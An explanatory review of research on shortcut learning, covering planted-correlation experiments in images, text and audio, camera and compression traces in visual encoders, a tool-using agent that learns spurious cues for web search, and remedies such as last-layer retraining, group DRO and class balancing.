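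The largest gap between this theory and pretrained networks is probably the starting point. In the XOR proof, training favours the shortcut because it has a head start over a core feature that begins from almost nothing. A pretrained network may already represent the core feature. Lim and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats in a set where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. The copy that started from random weights relied on colour. The other had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, and it relied mostly on the animals themselves. Its eigenvalues were also reversed, making the true label more available than colour. Pretraining can therefore make the core feature easier to learn than the shortcut, but this experiment shows this only for animals that the pretraining data covered well.

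## Experiments that plant a correlation in the training data

In the dog and cat pictures used by Lim and colleagues, a correlation between colour and species was planted in the training set and removed from the test set. Experiments like this let researchers set the strength of a shortcut instead of estimating it. They choose a cue, decide how often it agrees with the label during training, train the same model at several levels of agreement, and test each version on data where the link is missing or reversed.

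Researchers now plant correlations in text, images and audio. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) adds to each training text a token that agrees with the label with a chosen probability, and tests only on texts where the two disagree. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varies the correlation between cue and label in handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and tests on data where the cue appears with its usual training label only 5% of the time. In *SpurAudio* (2026), the cue is the background behind a sound, and accuracy on shifted data drops more when the sound and background are more strongly correlated in training.

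Only the planted correlation changes between versions of the training data, so a difference in accuracy is an effect of that correlation. An accuracy gap between groups in a natural dataset can't show that a correlation is the cause, since a group may be hard for other reasons, as MultiNLI's worst group seems to be. However, a planted cue may be stronger or cleaner than anything in natural data, so these experiments can't show how common the problem is.

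### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues control both the predictivity of the shortcut (how often it is right) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Each of their examples has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. These are drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $y\mu_c$ and $y\mu_s$, and have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The larger $\mu$ is, the more often the feature's sign matches the label. A $\mu$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.

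The network never receives the two features themselves. It receives 100 numbers that mix them:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input, and so more available, without making it any more informative.

An ideal classifier would compensate for the scaling factors. With predictivities of 90% for the core feature and 85% for the shortcut, it would weight the core feature and the shortcut in the ratio $\mu_c - 0.6\mu_s = 0.66$ to $\mu_s - 0.6\mu_c = 0.27$ and classify 90.7% of examples correctly. The shortcut therefore adds less than one percentage point to the 90% accuracy of the core feature alone.

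To find out what a trained network relies on, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. If the network's answers $\hat{y}_i$ are written as +1 and −1, their measure is

$$\text{reliance} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|.$$

A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the ideal classifier's. In the example above, the ideal classifier scores about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would score 0 and have a bias of about 0.67.

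When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one case that Hermann and colleagues plot in detail, the bias was 0.53. They trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples with squared-error loss, so these results are further evidence that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

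On the same data, with a shortcut scaled up 64 times and 85% predictive, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut, and networks with nonlinear activation functions were more biased than linear ones. A feature can also be more available without being larger. When Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, the trained networks were again biased toward the shortcut.

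Hermann and colleagues also prove, using some approximations, that a very wide two-layer ReLU network favours the more available of two equally predictive features, and that a linear network does not. The linear model of Puli and colleagues, by contrast, came to rely on a shortcut ten times as large as the core feature, probably because it could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut from the noise coordinates. The inputs of Hermann and colleagues vary along only two directions, so a linear model cannot memorise the exceptions and has to use the core feature to fit them.

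### Larger objects and busier backgrounds

In photographs, size is an obvious candidate for what makes a feature available. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing one circle and one square, placed at random. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour, and the core feature set the square's. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on these pictures. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the model's bias towards the circle grew as they enlarged the circle from one to five times its original area. With a circle four times as large, the bias persisted even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

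This could help explain why models so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them. To test the idea on Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on birds with matching backgrounds and fell steeply on birds with mismatched ones. An ideal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The same happened with celebrity portraits when the label was "attractive" and the possible shortcut was a smile.

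The next experiments kept the correlation fixed and changed the pictures. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when the bird was enlarged, and when the background had squares removed, was turned grey, had noise added or lost its fine detail. These effects also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new final layer trained on the birds, although pretraining weakened them. Predicting how much a model will rely on the background therefore requires knowing how much of the picture the background fills and how much detail it has, as well as how often it matches the bird.

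### Traces of the camera and the file format

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for cues that, unlike backgrounds, people mostly cannot see. Every photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and of later processing, such as JPEG compression, which shrinks the file by discarding fine detail. The researchers tested 47 encoders, networks that turn pictures into representations, from three families. The first family was trained to classify labelled photographs. The second, which includes DINOv2, was trained without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. The third, which includes CLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions.

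To test for processing traces, researchers gave each ImageNet picture a random setting, unrelated to its content, and trained a linear probe to predict that setting from the frozen representation. With six compression settings, guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. For caption-matching models, the probe's accuracy exceeded 80% on compression, and also on sharpening and resizing. The representations of models trained without labels generally held the least information about the settings.

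Camera settings are harder to test because researchers can't assign them after a photograph is taken. A probe might identify a long lens by recognizing a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore blacked out the central 95% of each picture, leaving a thin border, and put all of each photographer's work in either the training set or the test set. Every caption-matching model still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers. Accuracy rose when the researchers uncovered the pictures, which suggests that a photograph's subject carries information about the camera.

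A classifier may not use all the information that a probe can detect, so Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the traces interfere with recognizing objects. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test picture using the labels of the training pictures with the most similar representations. In one condition, the training pictures of the correct class had the same compression setting as the test picture, and all others had a different one. In the opposite condition, the pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting instead. A model that ignored compression would do equally well in both conditions. Many models did not, and the caption-matching models were the most affected.

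Accuracy fell only slightly when all the training pictures had one compression setting and the test picture had another, so a more ordinary test of this kind would have missed the effect. The compression did little damage to the pictures and misled the models only when it was correlated with class.

The camera had a similar effect. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and asked each model to find the matching picture. The task was harder when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. This alone lowered one model's accuracy from almost always right to below 85%.

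They couldn't determine why the models were so sensitive, because retraining the large ones is expensive and many of the training sets are private. Adding strong augmentations (random changes to the colour and sharpness of the training pictures) made a caption-matching model record much less about processing. But SigLIP, another caption-matching model, was trained without such augmentations and still recorded relatively little about compression, so their absence can't fully explain the sensitivity.

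### Tracing the sensitivity back to the training data

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that the models learn these traces because the traces help predict what is in the picture. Pictures of football, for instance, tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. If this explanation is right, the models' sensitivity to the traces should increase with the correlation between traces and content.

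To measure that correlation they used Cramér's $V$, which compares two sets of categories:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if the two variables were unrelated, $n$ is the number of pictures, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of categories in each variable. $V$ runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1. For compression settings and object classes, $V$ was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Both values are small, and part of each may be chance. With 1,000 classes and 1.28 million pictures, $V$ would be roughly 0.03 even if the variables were unrelated, unless the calculation corrects for this.

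Models pretrained on the larger ImageNet encoded more information about image processing and cameras than models pretrained on the smaller one, and this information interfered more with object recognition. This fits the proposal, but the two datasets differ in much more than compression, and the training recipes also differed somewhat.

The planted correlation gives much better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each picture received its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at each of several values of $p$, and $V$ was roughly equal to $p$.

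About 45 classes share each setting, so a classifier that used compression alone could get at most 2.2% of the pictures right, even at $p = 100\%$. The cue reduces 1,000 possible answers to about 45, so it is useful only in combination with the content of the picture.

To score the trained models, Stojnić and colleagues used the probe accuracy from the earlier study and a measure they call distraction:

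$$\Delta = |A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}}|.$$

$A_{\text{pos-same}}$ is the accuracy when training pictures of the correct class have the same setting as the test picture, and $A_{\text{neg-same}}$ is the accuracy when pictures of the wrong classes have that setting. The probe tests whether the representation contains information about the setting, and the distraction score measures how much the setting affects the answer.

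Both measures rose with $p$. At $p = 0$ the probe could barely identify the compression, and did worse than on a model trained on the original ImageNet. On ordinary test pictures, accuracy hardly changed at weak correlations but fell clearly at strong ones. On test pictures with the same planted correlation, accuracy rose. Someone who tested only on data like the training data would have concluded that the stronger shortcut improved the model.

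The correlation also changed the network's deeper layers. In every version, compression was easy to read from the early layers. In the later layers, it became harder to read in the model trained on the original ImageNet, but even easier in a model trained with a strong planted correlation. At $p = 100\%$, the representations of two example classes were almost completely mixed together and the pictures separated by compression instead, presumably because the model had never needed to tell two classes apart by content if their compression already distinguished them.

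Stojnić and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with two other network designs and with resizing instead of compression. Giving some classes a fixed setting and leaving the rest random seemed to affect the models more than a weak correlation across all classes.

For camera settings, they had to select pictures instead of altering them. They started with LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and kept the roughly 40 million that still had camera data attached. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The correlation between topic and camera settings was 0.396 in the strongest set, 0.255 in a random sample and 0.166 in the weakest. These values can't be compared with the ImageNet ones because the categories are different. Among models trained to match pictures with captions, those trained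 on the strongest set were the most distracted by the camera type, and those trained on the weakest were usually the least distracted, though the probe gave a less clear result.

The compression experiment isolates the cause. The LAION experiment is less tightly controlled because selecting pictures to strengthen a correlation also changes which pictures the model sees, although Stojnić and colleagues report that the overall mix of topics stayed broadly the same. The LAION experiment complements the compression experiment by starting from correlations that occur naturally.

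One of their results fits the explanation less easily. They trained models on artificial pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression settings. The probe still identified compression 29.9% of the time, well above the 16.7% expected from guessing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced traces from its own training pictures. Another possibility is that a model learns to ignore compression only when it varies within each class, as it did in the $p = 0$ pictures but not in the artificial ones.

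### Reducing the sensitivity

If the traces are a shortcut, it should be possible to make them less useful during training. Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet with different augmentations. Adding blur made the model less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining colour changes, blur and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities considerably. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive released models, was trained with the same combination.

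They also developed a correction for existing models. It adds a linear layer after the frozen encoder and alternates between training a classifier and training the layer. The classifier learns to identify the compression setting from the transformed representation. The layer then learns to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, while keeping the representation close to the original and pushing apart the representations of pictures that share a setting. The whole procedure runs ten times.

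The table gives the results for the ResNet-50. Distraction is in percentage points.

| Training | Probe: compression | Probe: camera maker | Distraction: compression | Distraction: resizing | Distraction: camera type | Object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 37.3% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Correction afterwards | 31.2% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
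| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 11.1% | – | – | – | – |

The correction used only compression labels, but it also reduced the distraction from resizing and camera type. Planting a compression link made models more sensitive to resizing and camera type as well. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the models learn a broad class of fine pixel-level traces, so weakening one weakens the others. In earlier work on visible shortcuts such as watermarks, by contrast, correcting one shortcut strengthened another.

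Together, the two remedies lowered this network's object accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly for the released models that Stojnić and colleagues corrected, including CLIP and SigLIP. The correction often helped on harder test sets of distorted pictures, artworks and sketches, mostly for the models that had been most sensitive, though it sometimes hurt DINOv2. The extra augmentations raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to cameras or compression, since training partly on grey pictures can make a network less dependent on colour.

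### Grammar against surface cues

With text, an experimenter can build training data in which two different rules fit every example, so that only the test shows which rule the model has learned. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used this design to study how much pretraining a language model needs before it relies on grammar rather than surface cues. They worked with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for a task.

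One experiment paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the other training sentences have neither, so a model could learn either rule. In the test sentences, the two rules give opposite answers. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and those given by the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule.

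Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Before comparing preferences, they checked that each model could learn both the grammatical features and the surface cues when there was no ambiguity. Even models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical features, but they strongly preferred the surface cues when both were available. Only the public RoBERTa preferred the grammatical features with some regularity.

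They also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that followed the grammatical rule but broke the surface rule. The public model needed few or none of these to follow the grammar reliably. In general, the more pretraining a model had, the fewer such sentences it needed. Similarly, in Lim and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats, a pretrained network learned to use the animal more easily than its colour. The amount of text is unlikely to be the only reason, because the public RoBERTa also had the largest architecture and was trained on more varied sources.

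### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would come to associate a subject area with a sentence pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned models from the open OLMo-2 family with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models had about a hundred times as much pretraining as RoBERTa, on some 3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

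They took pairs of related names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and grouped them by the type of relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each type had its own sentence pattern, which stated only that the two names were connected, so that the wording would not give away the subject. The training set had 21,606 sentences.

Shaib and colleagues tested whether the model could supply the second name when given the first, using the training wording and four variations. The table gives the share of correct answers for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already been trained to follow instructions. In each cell, the first number covers pairs in their own pattern ("in-domain") and the second covers pairs in a pattern from another subject area ("cross-domain").

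| Wording | Example for a place and its country | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
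| Random words, same parts of speech | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Moving a pair into another subject's pattern lowered scores by 41 to 54 points with the exact wording. Larger models did better on in-domain paraphrases, but the cross-domain loss did not shrink with size. The versions without instruction training gave similar results.

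Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to rely on syntax, sometimes over meaning. The drop is large and consistent, so the models had clearly learned something about the patterns. The evidence that this was syntax is weaker. If the sequence of parts of speech had been enough, random words in the same sequence should have worked too, but they mostly failed. The antonyms also don't clearly reverse the meaning, at least in this example. To "lack a superficial detachment" from something is, if anything, to be connected to it, so a model that understood the sentence might give the same answer.

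The vague wording causes another difficulty, because "Ontario is associated with" could end in "Canada" or "Toronto", and only the pattern indicates which kind of answer the experimenters want. In one of their examples, the model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "England", which counted as an error because the answer key had "London", though the sentence allows either. The pattern was arguably the only evidence of the relation in training, so it is hard to say that the model should have used something else.

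Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in released models, using tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They couldn't see which patterns each model had learned, so they counted a pattern as in-domain for a given question if the model answered correctly in that wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. On a task that asks for the sentiment of tweets, this is how accuracy changed from in-domain to cross-domain:

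| Model | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy hardly changed, while the two GPT models lost accuracy on every rewording. On a summarising task, GPT-4o-mini did better cross-domain with antonyms, at 0.70 against 0.47.

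These results are much weaker evidence than the planted experiment. Sorting the patterns by whether the model had already succeeded with them guarantees some of the drop, because a model that failed on one wording is likely to fail on a close synonym too. Some of the figures also appear to rest on very few items, since Llama's in-domain scores in the table are all multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies can confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4 was trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2 is known to have been.

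### Agents that learn the wrong reason to use a tool

In the experiments described so far, the shortcut affected a model's answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue that affected a decision the model made before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, as an agent, which is a language model that can use outside tools while it works. The agent could search the web or run Python code to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and receives a reward for each correct final answer.

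Each training run added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. The cue was a made-up web-index label, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags. After training, the agent received the same mathematics problems with and without the cue, so any difference in searching came from the cue.

The agent searched the web on 40.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with the web-index label, and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. On harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. The other two cues also had clear effects, ranging from 7.7 to 21.7 percentage points.

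Grading only the answers could easily miss this. On the school problems, the agent's accuracy was almost the same with the web-index label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Accuracy fell more with the answer-tag instruction, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding programming-related cues to the mathematics problems. These cues barely changed how often the agent ran Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with it. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but hardly improved on mathematics.

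The meaning of the cue also mattered. Putting the programming cues on the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. So the agent seems to have learned the association much more readily when the cue already suggested searching. Both conclusions come from comparing just one task that the agent learned with one that it did not.

In further runs, Yang and colleagues varied how consistently the answer-tag instruction accompanied the factual questions. The table gives the increase in needless searches, in percentage points, when the instruction was present.

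| Share of cued training examples that were factual | Harder mathematics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect disappears between 80% and 70%, but each row comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Other planted correlations also harm performance mainly when they are strong, though the threshold differs. On the handwritten digits in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, methods for countering the shortcut brought no substantial gain until the correlation exceeded 85%. At 95%, they brought gains of about 5 to 10 points.

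To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues rewarded the decision to use a tool as well as the final answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 for each unnecessary call. After this training, the cues raised needless searching by no more than 0.2 or 0.3 points, and accuracy on the mathematics problems held up. None of those problems required a search, so the results don't show whether the penalty also discouraged necessary searches.

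## Experiments that change the last layer or the training method

A classifier may fail on waterbirds in front of a forest because its representation lacks the information that separates waterbirds from landbirds, or because its last layer gives that information too little weight. The second fault takes much less compute to repair, because fitting a new last layer takes minutes even for ImageNet-sized data.

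### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested whether networks could recognize birds without the background. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of the same birds against plain grey.

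| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained on no pictures of birds against mismatched backgrounds, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on such pictures, which scored 95.5%. So it could recognise the birds, but a misleading background often led it to the wrong answer.

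This suggested a repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the ordinary training set.
2. Freeze the feature extractor $e$ and discard the classifier head.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
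4. Fit a new linear head $W$ on the frozen representations by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{i \in \hat D} \ell\big(W e(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat D$ is the balanced set and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The last term adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes the weights on unhelpful features to zero.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the resulting heads.

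The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column shows results for group DRO, which trains the whole network to perform well on its worst group.

| Dataset | Standard training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
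| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

The feature extractor stayed frozen, so the representation must already have contained the information behind these gains. The new last layer did have an advantage in the comparison, because it was trained on held-out examples that the other methods used only for tuning. Refitting it on the original training data worked less well, probably because the network had already memorised the exceptions in that data, which made their representations easier to separate than those of new exceptions.

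Pretraining on ImageNet might explain why the birds were so easy to recover, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test without pretraining. They used the kind of stacked pictures that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The upper half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the lower half showed something harder. When the upper digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% in its worst group. A linear classifier could still read the lower half from the frozen representation if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, which shows that a network can represent a feature without using it in its predictions. The classifier could not do this for cars and trucks. When the upper digit matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, the lower half could be recovered with high accuracy in every case, including cars and trucks.

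Retraining only the last layer partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. On pictures whose shape and texture point to different objects, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on a version of ImageNet with scrambled textures. This raised the figure to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the entire network on the scrambled pictures raised the shape figure to 81.4%, so much of the reliance on texture comes from earlier layers.

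### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues minimise

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ is now the number of training examples in group $g$. Always training on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Instead they keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all the weights summing to 1. Each step picks a group at random, draws an example from it and makes two updates:

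$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell.$$

Between the two updates, the algorithm divides all the group weights by their sum. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.01. Three groups have a steady loss of 0.2, and the fourth has a steady loss of 2.0. After 100 draws from each group, the fourth group's weight has risen to 0.67.

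This objective often achieves little on its own. A large network can memorise its training set, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group, so the worst group's loss is already about as low as the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked well only when they stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with very strong weight decay (10,000 times the usual value on Waterbirds) or by ending training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

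| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made standard training worse. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss leaves the smallest group poorly fitted. With strong weight decay, the standard network classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even on the Waterbirds training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

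Accuracy also drops more between training and test for small groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

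A simpler alternative is to draw from every group equally often. After tuning, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, against 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below standard training and far below group DRO. Fixed weights can fail because some groups are harder to fit than others and the right weights aren't known in advance. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. They also give a non-convex case with two examples, in which a compromise solution has a worst loss of 0.6. Under any choice of weights, however, the weighted average loss is lower for a solution that fits one example well and leaves the other with a loss of 1.0.

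### What group DRO changes in the network

Group DRO updates every layer, so its gains could come from a better representation or only from a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting a new last layer in the same way to differently trained networks. On Waterbirds, the new layer raised the standard network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points once both had new last layers.

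Much of group DRO's benefit therefore comes from how the last layer weights the features. This also clarifies why early stopping matters. Worst-group accuracy often fell late in training, but training a new last layer restored it, so the representation still contained the core feature and the old last layer had only given it less weight.

The choice of pretrained model made a larger difference than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 image models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, covering many designs and kinds of pretraining. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the original model's average accuracy. Each extra point of average accuracy went with about four extra points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and almost five on CelebA. Before retraining, the relationship was looser, and many Waterbirds models scored around 20% in their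 worst group regardless of their average accuracy. The best model, a large ConvNeXt pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after retraining.

Chest X-rays were an exception. Average accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation in worst-group results after last-layer retraining, which often brought no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that these models already weighted their features correctly.

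Waterbirds is a weak test of whether fine-tuning teaches a network the core feature. A ResNet-50 whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A large ConvNeXt reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. The larger version of ImageNet used to pretrain the ConvNeXt has many of the same bird species among its classes, so the model had probably learned to recognise them before fine-tuning.

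### When the representation lacks the core feature

The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar concerns a network that starts from small random weights and is trained on very few exceptions. These conditions may explain why its conclusion, that training never develops the core feature, seems to conflict with the findings above. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, which allows a closer comparison with the theorem. The table gives worst-group results after last-layer retraining.

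| Dataset | Random start | Pretrained on ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56% | 94% |
| CelebA | 86% | 88% |
| Satellite images (land use, by region) | 28% | 44% |

On Waterbirds, the randomly initialised network did little better than guessing between two classes, even with a new last layer. Its representation evidently held little usable information about the birds. On CelebA, pretraining hardly mattered. The Waterbirds training set has only 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds, while CelebA's has 1,387 blond men, so the number of exceptions may account for part of the difference between the results. CelebA's training set is also 34 times as large, and the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds might be too few for a network to learn to tell birds apart, even if the backgrounds were random.

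The stacked pictures help to separate these possibilities because those networks also started from random weights. With 1% or 5% exceptions, the representation held the core feature, but for cars and trucks the core feature was hard to recover when there were no exceptions. That fits the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which more frequent exceptions let the network learn the core feature alongside the shortcut. The fit is imperfect because a second digit or a piece of clothing could still be recovered with no exceptions. Apparently, a deep image network can preserve some information that it doesn't need in training, unlike the theorem's two-layer network.

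### Balancing the classes

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require labels for the suspected shortcut. Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary class labels, and it can still help the worst group because rare groups often belong to rare classes, as blond men do in CelebA. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to balance classes: removing examples from the larger class, drawing examples from the smaller class more often, and multiplying the smaller class's loss. The last two are equivalent on average, but removing examples leaves a smaller and less repetitive training set.

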